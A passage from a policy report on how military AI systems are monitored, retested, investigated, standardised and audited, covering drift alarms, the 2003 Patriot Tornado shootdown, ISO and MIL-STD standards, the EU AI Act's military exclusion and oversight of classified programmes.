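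The strategy has also been hard to judge by its results. War on the Rocks says the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects and did not state their status. If officials do field a model after a month, much of the evidence about it will have to come from monitoring.

### Logging and sampling outputs

Good monitoring starts before a system is fielded. The UK Ministry of Defence says one typical aim of planning is to decide how the team will monitor and report the system's performance throughout its life. American practice is uneven. KJZZ reports that three of ten project officials told GAO they did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

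The first step is to keep a log. For each output of a recognition model, a useful entry contains the original image, the time and place, the software version, the alert threshold, the label and the model's confidence. It also records what the screen showed, what the operator decided and how long the decision took. Investigators need the software version to rerun the case and the operator's decision to tell whether the model or a person made a mistake.

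Logging is harder in the field than on a server. A drone may lack the bandwidth to send every image, and a munition destroys its own memory when it hits the target. Engineers therefore have to choose in advance what the system transmits, which should include at least the last image before an attack and the label the system gave it.

The second step is to check a sample of the outputs, since nobody can review them all. A random sample of 200 gives almost the same precision whether it comes from 5,000 outputs or 500,000. The sample has to be random because reviewers who look only at outputs that operators rejected will overestimate the error rate and miss every error that an operator accepted. Reviewers should also decide what an image shows before they see the model's label, because they can rely too heavily on the label, just as operators do.

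A sample of alerts can reveal false alarms but not missed targets. To find missed targets, reviewers have to check images that the model left unmarked, where misses may be very rare. If one unmarked image in 1,000 contains an overlooked tank, a sample of 200 will include no such image about 82% of the time. Testers can learn more by adding images with known targets to the stream and counting how many the model finds, provided software prevents the test images from ever reaching a weapon.

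### Setting an alarm for drift

Suppose officials have accepted an error rate of 2%, and each week reviewers check whether 200 randomly chosen outputs were right or wrong. They should find four errors in an average week. Chance alone will produce five or more in over a third of weeks, so people would soon ignore an alarm set at five.

The programme sets its alarm at nine. If errors are independent and each output is wrong with probability *p*, the chance of an alarm in any week is

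1 − Σ C(200, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(200 − *k*), summed from *k* = 0 to *k* = 8,

where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* outputs from 200. For *p* = 0.02, the chance is about 2%, or roughly one false alarm a year. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the chance is about 41%, so the alarm will more often than not stay silent in the first week after the change.

Other rules give different results.

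| Alarm rule | False alarms when the error rate is 2% | Chance of catching a 4% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seven errors in a week | 11% of weeks | 69% in any one week |
| Nine errors in a week | 2% of weeks | 41% in any one week |
| 25 errors in four weeks | 2% of four-week periods | 92% in a four-week period |

With the alarm threshold at nine, a doubled error rate triggers the alarm after about two and a half weeks on average, and within four weeks 88% of the time. If the system produces 5,000 outputs a week, the doubling adds 100 errors a week, or around 250 before the alarm on average. Officials who consider that too many can lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, or pay for more adjudication. They should choose before fielding the system, because programme staff under pressure will be tempted to raise the threshold after the first alarm.

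The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a single convoy of unfamiliar lorries could produce nine errors in an afternoon and set off the alarm. The alarm would be worth investigating, but it would not mean the model had become worse everywhere. An overall rate can also hide a local failure. If a tenth of the outputs come from snowy areas and the error rate there rises from 2% to 20%, the overall rate rises only to 3.8%. The weekly alarm would miss this more often than not, but a reviewer who sorted the same 200 results by weather would expect to find about four errors in the 20 snowy images.

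### Why combat hides errors

All of this depends on ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of what was there. On a test range, someone can walk up to a vehicle and check what it is, but in combat the vehicle may have burned or driven away, and the enemy may hold the area. Often the only evidence is another image from the same drone, reviewed by an analyst who already knows that the system classified the object as a tank. If nobody attacks a suggested target, there may be no follow-up.

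Suppose reviewers can establish the truth for only 40 of the 200 outputs. They would then expect less than one error a week. An alarm set at four errors would go off falsely in just under 1% of weeks, but it would catch a doubled error rate in only about 7% of weeks. Lowering the threshold to three would raise false alarms to nearly 5% of weeks. The 40 outputs are also unlikely to be a random sample. They probably come from places that friendly troops later occupied or that other sensors watched closely, and the model may be more or less accurate elsewhere.

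Programmes can monitor other signs that need no ground truth. They can compare the brightness, angle and terrain of incoming images with the training data, and track the model's alert rate and its confidence scores. A sudden change warrants a closer look, but the alert rate may have risen because more tanks arrived. Steady confidence scores don't mean the model is still accurate, as the Air Force experiment with a second sensor showed.

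Public information about Maven shows how quickly an evaluation can become outdated. War on the Rocks reports that in evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time as of 2024, compared with 84% for human analysts. These are the latest public figures, and they predate the system's heavy use in the campaign against Iran. The gap may have closed or grown since then, and according to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon has no independent benchmarking infrastructure to find out.

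A force can recover some ground truth by sending teams to examine strike sites that it later controls, comparing its findings with reports from residents and aid organisations, and keeping a set of recent images in which other evidence has established what the objects were. When none of this is possible, the record should state that the error rate in use is unknown. Officials can then decide whether to continue on the basis of old tests or to narrow the conditions of use.

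### Retesting updates and going back

An update should reopen the approval if it could change what the approving officials relied on. Under JSP 936, a project must repeat its ethical risk assessment after material changes that alter its risk, and must re-examine human control and accountability when the context of use changes. The American counter-drone memorandum forbids the armed services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Both rules depend on the word "material", and programme managers who want to avoid delay have an incentive to read it narrowly.

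The safest approach is to define in advance which changes require a retest. For a model that identifies armoured vehicles, the list might include new parameters, a different camera, a changed alert threshold, a new region and any new use of the output. Changing a menu's colour would not require a retest, but hiding the original picture behind the label would, because it could affect how operators judge the alerts.

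A retest should use the same pass marks as the original test and compare the two versions condition by condition. Suppose an update cuts the false alarm rate from 2.0% to 1.5% overall but raises it from 2% to 6% at dusk. A unit that flies mostly at dusk would be better off with the old version. Testers should also use part of the independent test dataset for which the developer has received no scores.

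A rollback, or return to an earlier version, is often the quickest response to a bad update. It works only if the programme kept the old parameters, the matching software and the settings, and still has the right to run them. If the supplier hosts the model, it may have switched the old version off. Operators may also have changed their habits to suit the new version. A sensible programme therefore rehearses the rollback and measures how long it takes.

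A rollback cannot fix every fault. If the enemy has started to paint its vehicles differently, the old model will fail as well. If an agentic system has stored false conclusions in its memory, they may remain after engineers restore the earlier model. The fallback in such cases is to work without the system, which a unit can do only if it still has people who know how.

### Investigating an incident: the Tornado of 2003

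When something goes wrong, the first task is to preserve the logs, an exact copy of the software and settings, and the orders that applied at the time. Investigators can then rerun the case to see whether the system repeats its output, and test what would have happened with a different image, threshold or operator. They should treat near misses the same way, because these reveal similar faults before anyone dies. No settled common standard defines what counts as an incident, so each programme has to write its own definition.

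One of the best-documented reviews concerns Patriot, an older automated air defence system. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. Patriot classified objects using rules written by programmers, not machine learning. It mistook the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

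Britain's defence ministry published a summary of its board of inquiry in 2004, and the board traced the error to several causes. The criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world instead of the particular threat from Iraq. The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had paid too little attention to false alarms. The battery was working alone because some of its communications equipment had not arrived. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified the aircraft as friendly, had probably failed.

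The summary let the public understand the accident without revealing the software or its exact settings. It also showed that testing the classifier alone would have explained little, since the training, the missing equipment and a fault in the aircraft all contributed. But it came out more than a year after the accident. Less than two weeks after the Tornado was lost, another Patriot battery had shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Interim limits on a system therefore cannot wait for the final report. Under the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, a supervised system that defends a base against missiles might still be exempt from senior review.

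Inquiries into recent strikes also face the question of whether AI played any part. NDTV reports that the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. The report does not connect AI with the strike. Complete logs would let investigators establish whether an AI system had suggested or ranked the target, which they might otherwise be unable to do.

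### Suspending and withdrawing a system

JSP 936 requires the organisation to halt deployment or development safely if severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or there is a risk of catastrophe. The halt lasts until the organisation can manage the risk. A system in operation that behaves outside acceptable limits must also be withdrawn until the appropriate officials have reviewed it.

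To apply such a rule, someone must have the authority to stop the system and must know when to use it. A workable plan names that person and a deputy for each unit, and ties the decision to events they can observe. For example, they might restrict the armoured-vehicle model to daylight after two alarms in a month, but would suspend it immediately after a confirmed attack on a protected vehicle. The plan should also specify who can lift the suspension and what evidence they need. Preferably, the programme manager would not make that decision alone, because they have a deadline to meet.

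Suspending a system also carries risks. Soldiers who lose a drone defence during an attack may be in more danger than they were with a faulty one, so the British rule calls for a safe halt and not simply an immediate one. A unit may also keep using a poor system because it no longer has enough analysts to do the work by hand. Officials can estimate both risks in advance by running exercises with the system switched off.

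A force sometimes withdraws a model for reasons unrelated to its performance. Anthropic wanted to keep limits on the use of its models for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk, and the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the termination of contracts with companies that impose such limits. A replacement model then needs its own approval, even if the previous model had a good record.

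After permanently withdrawing a system, the programme has to find and disable every copy, including those on spare drones and those it gave to allies, and notify other teams that reused the model in their own products. It should keep the final version, its test results and its logs, because an inquiry into an attack may begin years later.

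## Technical standards proposed for military AI

Military AI programmes can set many of their own definitions, including what counts as an incident, which changes require a retest and how many errors trigger an alarm. Two ministries may therefore both announce that a drone "passed its tests" after quite different testing. A technical standard could make such claims comparable, but no published standard appears to do this for the battlefield performance of military AI systems. Readers may also learn much less from a certificate under existing standards than they would expect.

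An assessor can certify how an organisation manages its AI, how engineers carried out a project, how a product performed when measured, or whether its records follow an agreed format. Whether a company holds a management certificate does not reliably indicate how good its models are.

### Certifying the organisation

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the main standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It covers the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews through which an organisation controls its AI. To certify an organisation, an assessor reads its AI policy and risk assessments and checks whether managers corrected the faults that internal audits found. The standard is voluntary and applies to any organisation, including arms manufacturers, but a buyer can make certification a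 condition of a contract. A certificate shows that a supplier has a procedure for assessing risk, but it does not give the error rate of any product.

IEEE's *PARs Under Development*, a list of standards projects, includes a plan to certify organisations for the ethical oversight of their AI work. It also lists a finished standard, IEEE 3119-2025, for buying AI and automated decision systems. A defence ministry could adopt this standard voluntarily, but an assessor would then examine the ministry's purchasing procedures, not the weapon.

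NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board met on 7 February 2023 to start work on a responsible AI certification standard for the alliance's members. According to NATO (2023), the standard would include quality controls and help companies and institutions check that new projects complied with international law and the alliance's values. The board was due to finish by the end of 2023. NATO does not appear to have announced that the standard is complete, and it is unclear whether the work continued. In slides from May 2024, NATO (2024) was still presenting the board's general aims, beginning with building trust.

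The standard was meant to let assessors check whether systems meet NATO's six principles of responsible use. One of them, reliability, calls for testing throughout a system's lifecycle, but NATO allows this testing to follow either its own certification procedures or national ones. Without a common standard, two allies can both claim to follow the principle based on different tests.

### Certifying the engineering process

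ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 describes the processes that engineers carry out over a system's life, from defining requirements to disposal. The Pentagon recognises it as a common framework, according to NDIA's *IEEE 15288 Meets Lean Agile*, a paper from a US defence industry association. In February 2026, ISO published a new edition of a companion standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7, which sets requirements for systems engineering on defence projects (ISO, 2026). A defence agency can make this companion standard binding on a supplier through a contract. An assessor would then examine engineering plans, requirements and review records. To find out what the supplier had to do, a member of the public must buy the standard, which costs 181 Swiss francs.

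ISO/IEC 5338, published in 2023, takes a lifecycle used for defence systems in general and adapts it to AI, adding processes for preparing data and for continuing to validate a model after release. The standard is voluntary and does not exclude military use. An assessor would look for records of where the data came from and of the repeated validation, but the standard does not set a minimum score for the model.

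The nine-stage lifecycle used by GC REAIM and the AutoPractices Project comes from IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), which identifies technical considerations that bear on legal requirements and human responsibility. IEEE is a standards body, but it published the framework as a white paper, not a standard. As of September 2025, the group that wrote it had no approved standard, and IEEE listed no project to develop one. A supplier can follow the framework's advice, but assessors have no agreed requirements for certifying the result.

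The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, covers hazards in hardware and software from design to disposal and binds suppliers through their contracts. Document Center's *MIL-STD-882* shows that if a contract cites the standard without naming specific tasks, only the sections on definitions and general requirements are mandatory. An auditor therefore has to read the contract to know what the supplier was required to do.

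Engineers who follow the standard list the hazards, rate how severe and how likely each one is, reduce the risk and ask an official to accept the remaining risk. The likelihood of a software fault is hard to estimate, so for software they consider how much control it has. If the software could kill people and acts before anyone can intervene, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If it only supplies information for a person's decision, they do not have to analyse the detailed design or the code.

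Neither rule suits AI well, because inspecting code reveals little about learned behaviour, and a decision aid can receive less analysis even if the person making the final decision approves nearly all its suggestions.

A speaker at a 2023 NDIA conference noted that MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, had no guidance on AI or machine learning. Programmes must still assess the hazards that AI creates, according to AcqNotes, a guide to Pentagon purchasing. By 2024 a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, its members told another NDIA conference, though not all of them necessarily concern AI. If officials approved, the Air Force would prepare a new version, 882F, in increments. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes borrowing from the safety standard for cars, because MIL-STD-882E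 defines few specific ways to reduce a risk.

### Aviation and machine learning

Civil aviation has worked longer on certifying learned behaviour. EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, and its American counterpart SAE International formed a joint committee in 2019. The committee's first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), set out what a standard for machine learning in safety-critical aircraft and ground systems would need. The resulting draft standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

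In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish the standard in June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development. By late October, the target had moved to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*. A separate study of how far the standard suits reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

Once the standard is finished, an aviation regulator or a military airworthiness authority could accept it as a way to show that an aircraft meets the law. Until then, nobody has to follow it. It covers aeronautical systems, so it would probably not apply to a recognition model on an army lorry. The evidence available to an assessor will depend on the final text, but is likely to include data requirements, training records and tests of the trained model.

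The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, calls this kind of evidence "learning assurance". EASA managed a two-year project in which three companies and laboratories looked for concrete ways to provide it, which suggests that the principle was clearer than the method. An armed force that borrows the standard would also need someone with the authority to enforce it. Assaad and Hepworth point out that an aircraft depends on its regulators and maintainers as well as its designers and pilots.

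### Certifying performance and records

Standards for measured performance are scarcer. ISO/IEC 24029 describes methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks but leaves the user to set the pass mark. DoD Manual 5000.101 similarly requires measures such as recall without setting minimum values. In August 2025 the Pentagon announced a standard for human readiness levels, a counterpart to its scale for rating how mature a technology is. According to DSIAC's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), the department previously had no such measure. Such a rating could show that a model works well but its screen does not suit the soldiers who will use it.

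A fixed score also does not reliably reveal rare failures. A workshop reported on by SERC (2026), a US research centre for systems engineering, recommended "optimization-based falsification", an automated search for conditions under which a safety claim is false. A standard could require such a search and set its minimum duration.

Format standards cover the records themselves. SPDX 3.0, a standard for listing software components that the Linux Foundation published in 2024, includes fields for AI models and datasets. It is voluntary and does not distinguish military from civilian products. Requiring such a list in contracts could help fill the gap Lugo and Davis found in US guidance on linking each release to its training data. The SERC workshop goes further and treats alerts, fallbacks and the means of disabling a model as items to trace and audit. An assessor can tell from the records whether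 every field is filled in, but needs the data and the model to check whether the entries are true.

### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

A law can give a technical standard much more force than a contract can. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk civilian systems to be accurate and robust, and a system that follows the official European standards is presumed to meet these requirements. But Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation uses them.

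The exclusion depends on purpose, so the Act may cover one use of a model and exclude another. A company that sells a vehicle-recognition product to both border police and an army has to meet the Act's requirements for the police version. The army might benefit from the resulting documents, though they would describe tests for police work rather than for a battlefield. The Act does not require such documents for a product made only for the army.

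The European Defence Agency has issued advice on trustworthy AI for defence. One annex lists the people affected by an example drone that can attack autonomously, from the operator and commanders to civilians near the target. It recommends involving several of these groups in the design. The advice could help a ministry write requirements, but it does not replace the legal duty that the Act leaves out.

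### One requirement under two standards

Two standards can differ widely in how they treat robustness to changed conditions, such as the need for a model that marks armoured vehicles to keep working when the light or weather changes.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which seek a mathematical proof about a neural network instead of testing a sample of inputs. One property it covers is stability. The tester chooses an image *x* and a limit *ε* on how much the brightness of any pixel may change. The model *f* is stable around that image if

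*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ such that |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*.

A proof of stability covers every possible image within the limit, while ordinary tests cover only the images someone tried. The assessor would see the images, the limit, and either the proof or a counterexample. But the tester chooses the images and the limit. A model can also be stable but inaccurate, for example if it classifies a lorry as a tank at every level of brightness. And a proof about small changes in brightness does not apply to snow, which hides the outline of a vehicle.

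Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers start by identifying possible harms, and might record the hazard that the model labels a snow-covered civilian lorry as a tank and people die. They should first try to eliminate the hazard through design, then turn to protective features, warnings and finally instructions to soldiers. They would therefore consider retraining the model on snowy images before adding software that hides its labels in snow, and both before ordering soldiers not to fly in snow. The assessor would see the hazard, the chosen remedy, the evidence that it works and the signature of the official who accepted the remaining risk.

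The military standard would lead a competent team to think about snow, but it sets no required number of snowy test images and no limit on errors, so a team could meet it with a weak test and a lenient official. A team using the ISO method could produce a flawless proof without ever considering snow. A programme that needed robustness would have to use both, and add its own limits and field trials.

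### How a conforming system can perform badly

A process standard can fail even when engineers follow it honestly. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on images from many climates but validated only in temperate Europe. Repeatedly adjusting the model to do well in Europe may make it perform worse elsewhere.

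Suppose engineers train twenty versions of the armoured-vehicle model, test each in Europe and keep the one that finds the most tanks. In this invented example, the version they keep finds 95% of tanks in Europe but would find only 60% in the tropics. Because they test only in Europe, they reject a version that finds 93% of tanks there and would find 90% in the tropics.

An assessor would find a written requirement, a dated test plan, twenty sets of results and a sound reason for choosing the version that was selected. The data card would also list tropical images, which might reassure a commander about to send the model to the tropics. But the chosen version would miss 40 of every 100 tanks there, compared with 10 for the rejected version. A stricter audit of the same process would not help unless the standard also required a test in each region of intended use.

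### The CNAS model practices

In December 2024, after almost two years of unofficial talks, a group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a set of 22 proposed practices for testing military AI. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the practices, which include a rigorous process to identify and correct hazards before a force deploys a system in a new operational context, or when the system's surroundings change significantly. Under this practice, the move to the tropics would require new work to identify and correct hazards.

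Testers should identify possible catastrophic errors in advance, especially in strategic command systems, and plan how to detect and prevent them. For language models, they should examine fine-tuning and the documents a system retrieves especially closely. Governments should coordinate their methods with civilian standards. Until they have more experience, they should follow the precautionary principle and pause to review a product when its effects are unknown or disputed.

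The practices are not binding and set no error limits, so assessors can use them to decide what to ask but not to determine whether a system passes. The experts leave governments to consider which practices could become part of a political or legal agreement and how to enforce it.

They also suggest that governments and international agencies consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" in exercises or operations. Such standards would have to define the term. A separate US proposal, described by the law firm Wiley in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, would cover a wider range of events, including those in which an AI system could foreseeably cause unintended harm, exceeds its approved limits or performs materially worse. Pentagon staff and contractors could report these events and exploitable weaknesses.

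The difference matters for near misses. If a model labels an ambulance as a troop carrier and an officer rejects the label, nobody is hurt, so the event might not count as a high-consequence incident. It probably would count under the US proposal, because it could have caused harm. A force that used the narrower definition would report fewer incidents even if its model made just as many mistakes. Two states would need the same definition before anyone could compare their totals.

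### A consortium that writes the tests

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who include AI researchers at Harvard and a scholar at the US Army War College, propose a voluntary consortium of states. Members would jointly write validation protocols for weapons and decision aids that use AI in targeting. Each government would test its own systems with its own staff, so it would not have to show those systems to anyone else.

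The protocols would include tasks for measuring behaviour, minimum performance levels for when conditions change, and a record of failures that appeared only after deployment. For example, a protocol might set how far a recognition model's recall may fall when it moves from European farmland to jungle. The researchers prioritise performance in realistic conditions over explaining how a model reaches its answers, because methods of explanation are poorly standardised. They prefer a permanent forum to a treaty so that members can revise the protocols as the technology changes.

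States would have some reason to join, because only members would help write the criteria. The researchers compare the process to the development of internet protocols. But computers must follow those protocols to communicate with each other, whereas a missile can fly without being validated. The consortium would therefore need another incentive, such as allies refusing to buy or connect systems that had not passed validation.

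The proposal is also unclear about who checks the results. States would do the testing themselves, yet the consortium could "coordinate audits, verify compliance" and serve as a reference point for certification. If the consortium sees only each state's report, its members cannot tell whether the state did what they agreed it should. If it examines the test data, states lose some of the secrecy that makes the plan attractive. The paper is a policy position, and the researchers did not draft or test a protocol.

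### Are common standards worth having?

The strongest reason for common standards is that they make test results comparable. If two allies each report 95% recall (the share of tanks their model detects), but one tested only on tanks in open fields and the other included tanks under trees, the figures cannot be compared. A shared test would set these conditions in advance, which would also help a legislature compare bids from two suppliers.

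Forces that fight together need compatible radios and a shared understanding of what the data they exchange mean. A drone might send the label "tank, 90% confidence" to another country's tracking software. The receiving force needs to know whether nine in ten such labels are correct or whether the figure is only the model's internal score. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025) argues that the Pentagon must address risks from groups of autonomous systems as well as from individual ones.

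A common vocabulary would also help. *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost* (Yamada and Schaefer, 2025) calls for a US military standard that treats autonomy as something forces add in layers. Its example is a Ukrainian attack in which people assigned the tasks and launched more than a hundred drones, while software helped with navigation and timing. Calling the whole operation "autonomous" would hide that division of work. Clear terms would also let suppliers prepare one set of evidence for several customers instead of guessing what each ministry means by "reliable".

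The objection that standards go out of date is serious. Aviation's committee has worked since 2019 without publishing its main standard, while the Pentagon wants to adopt new frontier models within 30 days. The U.S. Department of Defense (2025) warns in its testing guidebook that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests. But some requirements go out of date slowly. A rule that every recall figure must come with the software version and the number of vehicles tested would suit next year's model as well as this year's, though a rule about how to inspect one type of neural network might not.

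States may also agree only on standards that the least careful of them already meets. The CNAS practices show how this can happen, since several are only recommendations that governments "consider" an action. A low minimum is still useful if it rules out the worst conduct, but harmful if ministries present it as proof of high quality. Close allies could agree on stricter rules among themselves, as NATO apparently intended.

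Dorsey and colleagues warn that lifecycle rules could become an empty checklist. To prevent this, they recommend recording how a system performed in operations and using the lessons in design and testing. A standard could also require an assessor to rerun a sample of tests and compare the results with those on file. This costs more than reading documents and requires access to the model, but a supplier would find it much harder to pass with paperwork alone.

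The effect on rivals is harder to judge. An enemy could use a public list of required tests to find conditions that testers had ignored. As with procurement rules, governments can publish the method but keep the exact images and limits secret. Better test methods might also help a rival build better weapons. Everyone would benefit if the rival's air defences stopped mistaking airliners for bombers, but not if its drones became better at finding hidden troops.

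On balance, there is a good case for common rules on how to measure and report performance, but a weaker one for a single pass mark. The acceptable number of errors depends on the weapon, the place and the alternatives, so a limit that suits a drone over open sea could be reckless over a town. Under common rules, governments would still have to choose and explain the limit, but readers of their reports could tell what the figures meant.

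The table gives the position of the main documents and proposals in late 2026.

| Document or proposal | What an assessor could certify | Status | Does it bind anyone? | Military use | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management | Published 2023 | By contract | Not excluded | Policies, risk assessments, internal audits |
| NATO certification standard | Projects' compliance with NATO principles | Begun 2023; completion unconfirmed | Unclear | Yes | Unknown |
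| ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7 | Engineering process | New edition 2026 | By contract | Written for defence | Plans, requirements, review records |
| IEEE defence framework | Nothing | White paper, 2024 | No | Written for defence | None specified |
| MIL-STD-882E | Safety process | Under revision in 2024; outcome unclear | By contract | Yes | Hazard records, tests, risk acceptance |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Development of machine learning for aviation | Draft | No | Possible if a military authority adopts it | Probably data, training and test records |
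| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Robustness of a neural network | Published 2023 | By contract | Not excluded | Proofs or counterexamples |
| SPDX 3.0 | Format of records | Published 2024 | By contract | Not excluded | List of software, models and datasets |
| CNAS model practices | Nothing yet | Expert proposal, 2024 | No | Yes | Test plans and hazard reviews, if adopted |
| Consortium protocols | Measured performance | Proposed 2025 | No | Yes | Each state's own test results |

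## Auditing classified programmes within a state

Common rules for reporting test results help only the people who are allowed to read the reports. For a classified military AI system, nearly all of those people work for the same state as the developer. Domestic oversight depends on the few bodies with permission to examine the system, and on how much they can tell everyone else.

### Three barriers to the file

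Governments classify information by the damage its release could do. The United States has three levels: confidential, secret and top secret. To open a file, a reader must have a clearance at the right level and also need the information for their work.

The Pentagon adds special access rules to its most sensitive programmes. Each programme has its own list of approved people, and the department does not publicly acknowledge some of them, so an auditor with a top secret clearance may never learn that a programme exists. The department normally reports on these programmes to the defence committees of Congress every year. The defence secretary can withhold details from that report, but must then give them to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee.

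Supplier confidentiality is a separate barrier, because a security clearance does not entitle an auditor to a company's trade secrets. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that an Air Force respondent told GAO, Congress's audit office, that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Unless the contract secured access, an auditor has to rely on what the supplier chooses to show. War on the Rocks describes the Pentagon's dependence on suppliers' own benchmarks as a "rent-a-bench" model.

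Classification, special access rules and supplier ownership can all restrict an audit of the same system. Suppose a model that recognises armoured vehicles has flight logs classified as secret, tests of enemy countermeasures held under special access rules, and training images that belong to the supplier. An auditor with a secret clearance could count the model's alerts and might truthfully report that the programme keeps good records, but could not find out which paint patterns hide a tank from the model or whether its training images included snow.

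Secrecy also hinders a programme's own staff. A Marine Corps respondent told GAO that the Pentagon's tools for responsible AI were not available in the classified environment. Auditors may not have a complete list of what to examine. In 2022, GAO found that the Pentagon's inventory of AI projects left out classified activities, according to HS Today's *GAO Tells DOD to Improve AI Strategies, Inventory Process, and Collaboration Guidance*. Officials promised to address this in later phases.

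### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Test results can show an enemy how to defeat a system. If the armoured-vehicle model finds 95% of tanks by day but only 55% at dusk, an enemy who knew this could move 100 tanks at dusk and expect 45 to go unnoticed, compared with five by day. A list of successful countermeasures would help the enemy even more.

Training data need protection too. Satellite images reveal the satellite's resolution and which places it monitors. Some images come from allies, who may forbid their release. Facts that are harmless separately can also reveal a weakness when combined. The dates of a test, local weather records and a contractor's job advertisement might together show that nobody has tested a drone in fog.

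Officials can use arguments for secrecy to hide mistakes. The US presidential order on classification forbids them to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to avoid embarrassment. This rule is hard to enforce because only people with access to the information can tell when someone has broken it.

The best-known American case concerns an Air Force B-29 bomber that crashed in 1948 while carrying secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians on board sued for the accident report. In 1953 the Supreme Court, without reading the report, accepted the government's refusal to release it. The Air Force later declassified the report, which described poor maintenance and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. In 2005 a federal appeals court still declined to reopen the case, because the original claim of secrecy could reasonably have covered the workings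 of the aircraft itself. A court that does not read the document has little chance of telling whether a secrecy claim is justified.

### Who may look, publish and stop

The United States and Britain divide oversight among several bodies, whose powers differ widely.

| Body | What it may demand | What it may publish | Can it stop a programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US operational test office | Any Pentagon record it considers necessary | Annual report to Congress, with an unclassified version | It can delay full production of a major weapon |
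| Pentagon inspector general | Pentagon records; suppliers' documents by subpoena | Reports without the secret passages | No |
| GAO | Departments' records; it can sue for most of them | Public reports, and restricted ones for cleared readers | No |
| Defence committees of Congress | Testimony and documents, by subpoena if necessary | Reports, with secret matters in classified annexes | Yes, if Congress refuses the money or changes the law |
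| US courts | Evidence in a case, unless the government establishes that it is a state secret | Judgments | Yes, if someone can bring a case |
| UK Defence Safety Authority | Safety records from the armed forces | Annual and accident reports | It can halt an unsafe activity |
| UK National Audit Office | Documents it reasonably needs | Reports to Parliament | No |
| House of Commons Defence Committee | Witnesses and papers, though ministers can withhold secrets | Reports without the secret passages | No |
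| UK courts | Evidence in a case, some of it in closed session | Judgments, partly closed if necessary | Yes, if the government has acted unlawfully |

Some of the DOD inspector general's powers have exceptions that matter for AI. The defence secretary can stop audits of sensitive operations or intelligence, though Congress must be told. The president can dismiss the inspector general, as Donald Trump did in January 2025. Some of the inspector general's published work is also redacted, including the 2024 evaluation of the effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's governance and purchasing.

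GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them. When it recommended that the armed services write continuing user feedback into their test plans, the Navy refused and said its existing policy was enough, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. GAO replied that the recommendation was still valid, but only Congress could have taken the matter further.

In 2003, after a public outcry, Congress ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon plan to search large collections of records for signs of terrorism. A classified annex to the same law let some of the tools continue elsewhere for foreign intelligence, so the public saw the project end without learning how much of it had survived.

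British courts can examine secret evidence in closed session, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the excluded party but generally cannot discuss the evidence with them. In 2019 the Court of Appeal, after hearing some of the evidence this way, ruled that the government had approved arms exports to Saudi Arabia unlawfully because ministers had not assessed whether earlier Saudi air strikes in Yemen had broken the laws of war. The government suspended new licences while it reconsidered, and resumed them the following year. Campaigners could bring the case because the exports were public knowledge, but they could not easily challenge a targeting aid whose existence was secret.

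### The shrinking American test office

Of the American bodies in the table, only the operational test office routinely judges whether weapons perform in realistic missions. Its director reports directly to the defence secretary. By law, a major weapon cannot normally enter full production until it has completed operational testing and the director has reported on it to Congress.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. War on the Rocks reports that the office had seven days to make the change. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

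Testing continues because each armed service has its own operational testers, but they answer to the service that wants the weapon. The central office has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, and their test plans no longer need its approval. Congress also loses a regular independent account of how those programmes perform.

The office's power over full production already suited AI poorly. A missile goes into full production once, but a software programme may release a new version every few weeks and never reach a comparable decision. War on the Rocks argues that the office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models, and that no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI at the scale required. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to do the work and provided no money.

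### What GAO could find out

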